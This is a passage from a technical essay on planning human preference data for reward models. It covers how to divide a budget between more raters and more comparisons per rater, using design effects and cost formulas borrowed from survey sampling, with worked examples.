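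The quality of the chosen models also depended on who the raters were. Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the American population than representative groups of the same size did. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better models for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who were not white. No group could find a model that suited everybody. Even the most popular model, shown next to three others, would be a person's first choice only 45 per cent of the time.

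*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found a similar pattern among 36 participants who rated responses. The average ratings of larger groups correlated considerably better with the average of the remaining participants. Averaging several runs of the same language model helped only modestly, much as averaging repeated answers from one person would.

In both studies, however, 10 times as many people also meant about 10 times as many ratings. The experiment with Reddit summaries varied the number of comparisons but kept the number of raters at 20. None of these experiments varies the number of raters while holding the total number of comparisons fixed, and the first two do not train a reward model. They show that small groups can be unrepresentative, but not how much of the improvement a developer would get by spreading the same comparisons over more people.

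Community Alignment already contains enough data to test the effect of having more raters. Researchers could train one reward model on 3,600 comparisons by 3,600 people and another on about 3,600 comparisons by 54 people who made 67 each, then test both on people in neither group. The two subsets should have the same mix of languages, countries and prompts. Otherwise, a difference caused by more varied prompts could be mistaken for an effect of more raters.

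### What raters choose for themselves

Raters who write their own prompts differ in what they ask as well as in what they like. In PRISM, older people discussed elections and travel more often than younger people did, and women and non-binary people discussed gender more often than men. The subject also affects which model raters prefer. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where raters could discuss anything.

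This is not a problem for the PAC bound, since V_b is meant to include differences in what people ask, but it is for a developer deciding whether to personalise. If two people favour different models only because one asks about abortion and the other about recipes, a rater-blind model that reads the prompt can serve both. Shared prompts remove this ambiguity, but in Community Alignment they cover only the opening turn, and raters wrote every later prompt themselves.

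Later turns also break the theorem's assumption that a rater's comparisons are independent once the rater is known. In PRISM, the first choice in a conversation determines which model writes all the later responses. A typical rater's 19 comparisons come from six conversations, so they contain less independent information than 19 separate questions would.

Raters can also show how their preferences differ only if the responses differ in ways they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues found that when they drew four responses from a language model in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. When they asked the model for four responses with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. If all the responses to a grieving user offer secular comfort, a religious and a non-religious rater may well make the same choice. V_b will then be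 small, even though the two would disagree strongly about a response that mentioned faith. Community Alignment used the second method for most of its opening responses, so its raters probably had more to disagree about than PRISM's.

On an open website, people also decide how much they contribute. Suppose that 900 of Arena's 90,000 users had cast 100 votes each, and the others had cast the remaining 150,000. The between-rater part of the error would be as large as if only about 6,200 people had each cast the same number of votes. If heavy users also have unusual tastes, the average loss is biased towards those tastes, and collecting more votes in the same way does not correct this. Averaging each person's loss first would give everyone equal weight, but most people's averages would be based on one or two votes. Excluding the less active people, as Bose and colleagues did, makes individual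 tastes easier to measure, but the results may not apply to occasional users.

A dataset can only represent the kinds of people who contributed to it. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on Arena, while going along with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the raters may not be the only cause. But if Arena's visitors have different standards from the people a developer wants to serve, adding another 90,000 visitors would only make the estimate of the visitors' standards more precise.

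## Calculations for planning a collection of comparisons

Survey statisticians have long planned collections with the same structure. To save on travel, a national household survey usually samples villages or districts and then interviews several households in each. Households in one village resemble each other, as one rater's comparisons do. The variance of the survey's average has the same formula as the variance of a reward model's measured loss, V_b/m + V_w/(mn), with villages in place of raters and households in place of comparisons. Formulas from the sampling textbooks of Leslie Kish and William Cochran therefore also apply to comparisons.

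### What a dataset is worth in independent comparisons

Let ρ be the intraclass correlation of the loss, with raters as the groups:

ρ = V_b/(V_w + V_b).

The design effect is then

(V_w + n·V_b)/(V_w + V_b) = 1 + (n − 1)·ρ,

which is the form that Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, give for households in sampled areas. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent comparisons that would measure the loss equally well. Further comparisons by the same raters can never raise it above m/ρ, which is 500 for 100 raters and ρ = 0.2.

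| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Effective size, ρ = 0.04 | Effective size, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7,353 | 3,571 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,016 | 481 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 244 | 50 |

The value 0.2 comes from the earlier worked example, and 0.04 is the rough estimate from Community Alignment for a model with one feature. Both are within the range that survey planners see. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong report in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey* that ρ is often below 0.01 for demographic variables but can reach 0.2 or 0.3 for socio-economic ones.

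### The best number of comparisons per rater when recruiting costs money

One comparison per rater is the best design if every comparison costs the same. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be feasible to have many raters who each provide only a few. A developer has to find, screen and train each person before the first answer. Let c_r be the cost of adding a rater and c_c the cost of a comparison. A budget C then pays for m = C/(c_r + n·c_c) raters, and the variance of the measured loss is

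(1/C)·(V_w/n + V_b)·(c_r + n·c_c) = (1/C)·[ V_w·c_c + V_b·c_r + V_w·c_r/n + V_b·c_c·n ].

Only the last two terms depend on n. The first of them falls as n grows and the other rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

n = √( (c_r/c_c)·(V_w/V_b) ).

Pettersson and Sisouphanthong give the same formula for households per village, with (1 − ρ)/ρ in place of V_w/V_b, and credit it to Kish. If the formula gives an n below 1, the developer should collect one comparison per rater. Fixed costs, such as software, do not affect n.

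Suppose adding a rater costs $5, a comparison costs $0.50, and the budget is $10,000. With V_w = 0.04 and V_b = 0.01, the formula gives n = √40, or about 6. The last column converts the standard deviation to ordinary log loss.

| Comparisons per rater | Raters | Total comparisons | Variance relative to n = 6 | Standard deviation of the measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,818 | 1,818 | 2.06 | 0.024 |
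| 3 | 1,538 | 4,614 | 1.14 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 1,250 | 7,500 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 12 | 909 | 10,908 | 1.10 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 666 | 13,320 | 1.35 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 181 | 18,100 | 4.31 | 0.035 |

Collecting six comparisons per rater gives about half the variance of collecting one per rater. The bound for a fixed model leads to nearly the same choice of n, the number of comparisons per rater. The bound falls from 0.0149 at n = 1 to 0.0109 at n = 5, then rises slightly to 0.0110 at n = 6.

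The prices are illustrative. PRISM and Community Alignment report raters' hourly pay, not the cost of adding a rater. But the formula needs only the ratio of the two costs, and Pettersson and Sisouphanthong point out that planners can use working time instead of money. If raters earn the same rate for training as for judging, the rate cancels out. Ten minutes of instructions and one minute per comparison give a ratio of 10, as in the example. Four hours of training would give a ratio of 240, and the best number of comparisons per rater would be about 31. On a website whose visitors vote unprompted, adding a rater costs almost nothing, so one vote per visitor is best.

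The variance changes fairly little near the optimum, so a rough estimate of the ratios is enough. If the true ρ were 0.04, the best n at these prices would be about 15, and a developer who chose 6 would get a variance only 23 per cent above the minimum. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong found a similarly flat optimum for a survey in Laos, where planners had chosen 15 households per village mainly for practical reasons. Adding a village cost 3.9 times as much as adding a household in urban areas and 6.1 times as much in rural ones. For ρ = 0.05, the best number of households per village was 9 in urban areas and 11 in rural ones, but using 15 was still 94 per cent as efficient as the best design in urban areas and 98 per cent as efficient in rural ones.

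Very large values of n are much harder to justify. The raters in HH-RLHF made about 1,500 comparisons each on average. Even with ρ = 0.04, collecting that many from each rater would be the best design for measuring a model's loss only if adding a rater cost as much as 94,000 comparisons.

### Estimating the variances from a pilot

A developer can estimate V_w and V_b from a small pilot if each record carries a rater number and each rater judges at least two pairs. Suppose that 200 people judge 5 pairs each, and that the current reward model, which was not trained on their choices, predicts them. The calculation has three steps:

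1. For each rater, compute the sample variance of the five losses. The average over raters estimates V_w. Say it is 0.040.
2. Compute each rater's average loss, and then the sample variance of the 200 averages. This estimates V_w/n + V_b. Say it is 0.018.
3. Subtract V_w/n, which is 0.008. The remainder, 0.010, estimates V_b.

If the losses were normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for V_b would run from about 0.006 to 0.014. The best n at the prices above would then be between 5 and 8, which is precise enough for planning. A pilot with 20 raters and 50 comparisons each has the same total number of comparisons, but its interval would run from 0.003 to 0.017 and the best n would be between 5 and 11. Real losses are skewed, so the intervals should be somewhat wider.

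In a small pilot, the estimate of V_b can be negative. Kalton and colleagues write that sample estimates of ρ are often negative. Treating a negative estimate as zero would make the best n unlimited, so the developer should set a maximum n in advance.

The pilot can also include some exact repeats. V_b does not require them, but a developer needs them to separate lasting disagreement from noise. Saravanan and colleagues calculate the exact bias of the simplest estimate of τ, the lasting disagreement on a pair. On average, the estimate is too low by (1 − μ²)/N, where μ is the average of the answers, each coded as +1 or −1, and N is the number of single answers about that pair. For an even split and 20 answers, the bias is 0.05, a quarter of the true value if τ is 0.2. The developer can use the formula to correct for it.

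### The variances belong to a model

Kalton and colleagues stress that the design effect can be quite different for different estimates from the same survey. For reward models, this means that V_w and V_b depend on which model's loss the developer measures, even if the raters stay the same.

This example uses the earlier population, in which half of all users prefer long answers, half prefer short ones, and everyone chooses the length they prefer in 80 per cent of comparisons. One model gives the longer answer a probability of 0.73 for every user. A rater-aware model gives 0.73 to the answer of the length the user prefers. The variances in the table are on the original log-loss scale. Adding a rater costs ten times as much as adding a comparison.

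| Quantity to measure | V_w | V_b | ρ | Best n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the rater-blind model | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 4 |
| Loss of the rater-aware model | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | As many as possible |
| Difference between the two losses | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 6 |

The rater-aware model has the same average loss for every rater, so a comparison by a new rater provides no more information than another by an existing rater, and it costs more. The third row applies if the developer wants to know which model is better. The pilot should then use the difference between the two models' losses on each comparison instead of either model's loss.

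V_b from an old model may therefore mislead a developer planning data collection for a new one. As personalisation improves, V_b should shrink and the best n should rise.

### When many raters judge the same pairs

*Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a set of lecture notes, lists three simplifying assumptions behind the survey version of the formulas above: random sampling at both stages, clusters of equal size, and equal numbers sampled from each cluster. The reward-model version also assumes that each rater receives fresh pairs.

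Suppose instead that R raters judge each pair, so that k comparisons cover only k/R different pairs. Some pairs are hard to predict for everyone. Let V_p be the variance of a pair's average loss from one pair to the next. It is part of V_w, and V_e is the rest. If all raters draw from the same pool of prompts, the variance of the measured loss is

V_b/m + R·V_p/k + V_e/k.

With 1,000 raters, 10 comparisons each and V_p = V_e = 0.02, the standard deviation in ordinary log loss is 0.017 when every comparison uses a new pair. It rises to 0.026 when 10 raters judge each pair and to 0.067 when 100 do. Too few pairs cause the same kind of error as too few raters. The proof of the PAC bound also fails when raters judge the same pairs, because their average losses are no longer independent.

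Shared pairs are useful for other purposes. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They wanted to evaluate which of two finished models answers more like people do. They fitted simulations to five datasets, including ratings of toxic comments and of chatbot safety. One simulated model answered exactly as the raters did on average, and the other deviated by a set amount.

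The best division of ratings between items and raters depended on the measure. Accuracy, which compares majority answers, usually worked best with one or two raters per item. Total variation compares the whole distribution of answers, and one or two answers give little information about a distribution. It worked best with between 40 and 240 raters per item when the deviation was 0.3, and needed only 250 to 1,000 ratings in total. These numbers do not apply directly to preference data, because the simulated models gave as many answers per item as the raters did, whereas a reward model gives one probability.

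Other studies of evaluation disagree in the same way. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible for a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best allocation depends on the objective.

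*Forest vs Tree* treats the answers to one item as independent of the answers to every other item, although the same people usually rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In the toxicity dataset, the comments came in batches of 20, and the same raters judged every comment in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together, the design effect raised the smallest total that reliably separated the two models by accuracy from 500 to 2,500 ratings. The researchers tried only a few totals, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

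The nearest evidence on training comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained language models to predict what share of people would prefer a response, using either 50,000 prompts with one label each or 5,000 prompts with ten. With Gemma-2-9B, the model trained on more prompts agreed with the majority in 87.1 per cent of cases, compared with 83.1 per cent for the model trained on fewer. They conclude that a variety of prompts is a better use of the budget than repeated labels.

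That conclusion needs a fairer test, because the first model learned by reinforcement learning and the second by imitation. Changing only the reward formula in reinforcement learning raised the squared error from 0.076 to 0.093, close to the 0.097 of the model with ten labels per prompt. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the second reward formula gave a larger error than ten labels per prompt. Also, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the labels by playing random personas, so they show little about how much real raters differ.

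### When some raters contribute much more than others

If raters make different numbers of comparisons, the ordinary average of n understates the design effect. Kalton and colleagues replace it with a weighted average,

n′ = (sum of the squared numbers of comparisons)/(total number of comparisons).

In their example, five areas supply 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households. The average per area is 20, or 26 if each area is weighted by its number of households. With ρ = 0.05, using the weighted average gives a design effect of 2.25 instead of 1.95.

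The correction is much larger for a typical crowd of volunteers. If 100 people make 82 comparisons each and 900 make 2 each, the total is 10,000 and the average is 10, but n′ is 67.6. With ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is about 700, compared with 3,571 if everyone had made 10.

The developer can recover some of this by changing the weights. Averaging the loss within each rater and then across raters raises the effective size to about 1,780. The most precise weighting gives each rater's average a weight proportional to 1/(V_b + V_w/n), where n is that rater's number of comparisons. In the example, this raises the effective size to about 1,980, and a heavy contributor counts 2.9 times as much as a light one instead of 41 times. But if heavy contributors have unusual tastes, only equal weights for all raters give the loss of an average user. Capping the number of comparisons per rater during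 collection avoids the problem.

### When raters differ from users

Suppose that students make up half of the raters but only a fifth of the users, and that the model's log loss is 0.40 for students and 0.60 for everyone else. The measured loss will be about 0.50, while the loss for users is 0.56. With 1,250 raters who make 6 comparisons each, the standard deviation of the measured loss is 0.017, much less than the bias of 0.06. Hiring 100 times as many raters in the same way would cut the standard deviation to 0.002 but leave the bias unchanged.

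If raters state whether they are students, the developer can give each student a weight of 0.4 and everyone else a weight of 1.6, so that both groups count in proportion to their share of users. Unequal weights reduce precision. Kalton and colleagues give the design effect from weighting as 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights, provided the weights are unrelated to what the survey measures. Here the design effect is 1.36, so 1,000 weighted raters give about the same precision as 735 raters with equal weights.

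Weighting increases the variance quickly when a group is scarce among the raters. If people over 65 were 2 per cent of raters and 20 per cent of users, the design effect would be 2.65. Among 1,000 raters, 20 people would represent a fifth of all users. Weighting cannot help if a group is absent, or if the older people who sign up for online tasks have different tastes from those who do not.

Recruiting each group in proportion to its share of users avoids the need for weights and can make the estimate more precise. It fixes the number of raters from each group, so differences between the groups' averages no longer contribute to V_b. If those differences made up 30 per cent of V_b in the example with 1,250 raters, the estimate's variance would fall by 18 per cent, and the only extra cost would be for recruiting.

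### When some raters are careless

A rater who clicks at random picks each response half of the time. If a fifth of raters do this, a response that attentive raters prefer in 60 per cent of comparisons wins 58 per cent. Adding more raters of the same kind makes this estimate more precise without moving it towards 60. A developer who knows the share of random raters can correct the estimate by dividing its lead over 50 per cent by 0.8, but this multiplies the estimate's variance by 1.56.

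The alternative is to screen raters with pairs that have an obvious answer. Suppose each recruit judges seven such pairs and passes with at most one mistake. About 96 per cent of people who get each pair right with probability 0.95 would pass, as would 6 per cent of those who click at random. The seven comparisons cost $3.50 per recruit. Since the developer also pays for the people who fail, each accepted rater costs about $10.94 before the real comparisons begin.

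The formula for n then gives 9 comparisons per rater, and $10,000 pays for about 650 accepted raters. The variance is 67 per cent higher than it would be if all raters were attentive and no screening were needed. Screening is therefore slightly less precise than the correction, but it does not require knowing how many raters are careless. Screening is usually not possible when chatbot users judge answers to their own questions because, as Cai and Li point out, the platform controls neither the prompts nor how often a user answers.

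### What more raters cannot repair

Adding raters reduces only errors that vary independently between raters, not errors shared by everyone who works for the same vendor. Suppose the average loss has a variance of 0.001 between vendors, a tenth of V_b. With two vendors, this alone adds a standard deviation of 0.10 in ordinary log loss, six times the sampling error of the best $10,000 design. The developer could reduce this added error only by using more vendors or by making their procedures less alike.

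The choice of pairs sets another limit. If no pair contains an invented quotation, a million raters cannot show how much people dislike one.

The limits of rater-blind models and of single answers also remain, however many people take part.

### What to collect for each aim

The table shows how a developer might spend $10,000 at the illustrative prices. The first and third rows use V_w = 0.04 and V_b = 0.01.

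| Aim | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater-blind model | 1,250 | 6 | New pairs for each rater |
| The order of two responses by average utility | About 1,540 | 3 on average | The same pair, repeated |
| A model that adapts to individuals | 377 | 43 | Mostly new pairs, on which tastes differ |

For a rater-blind model, the formula for n strictly applies only to measuring a finished model's loss. Proposition 2 covers the model that training selects, and it leads to a similar plan. With a million candidate models, its limit is lowest at five comparisons per rater. The developer should record which rater made each comparison, even if the model does not use this information, and should set aside all the comparisons from some raters for testing. If a fifth of the 1,250 raters are set aside, the measured loss is within about 0.07 of the true loss in 95 per cent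 of collections. That is precise enough to detect a poor model but not to choose between two similar ones, unless the developer compares their losses on the same test comparisons.

Ranking by average utility is much more expensive. The second row uses the simplest form of Aiyer and Shao's streak method, with no limit on the number of answers. If most users are nearly undecided, they give three answers on average, which costs $6.50 per rater. Spending the whole budget on a single pair then measures the difference in average log-odds to within about 0.07. A developer with thousands of pairs cannot afford this for each one. It is cheaper to collect single answers for most pairs and repeated answers only where a mild majority may be outvoting a minority with strong feelings.

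For a model that adapts to individuals, the comparisons used to fit a rater's weights in effect add to the cost of recruiting that rater. If fitting takes 30 comparisons, each rater costs $20 before the first comparison that measures the loss. The formula then gives 13 further comparisons per rater, or 43 in total. With a million candidates, Proposition 2 gives about 8 instead of 13, because part of its limit depends only on the number of raters. The raters should include enough people with unusual tastes for the model to learn the features that matter to them. If the developer also uses these data to estimate the average user's loss, those raters should count for less in that estimate.

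The number of comparisons per rater used for fitting should match the number the developer can ask of a new user. If users will answer only 5 questions, the same budget pays for about 870 raters, each with 5 comparisons for fitting and 8 for measuring the loss. But judging by Barreto and colleagues' simulations, a developer who cannot ask new users for about 10 answers may do better with a rater-blind model.
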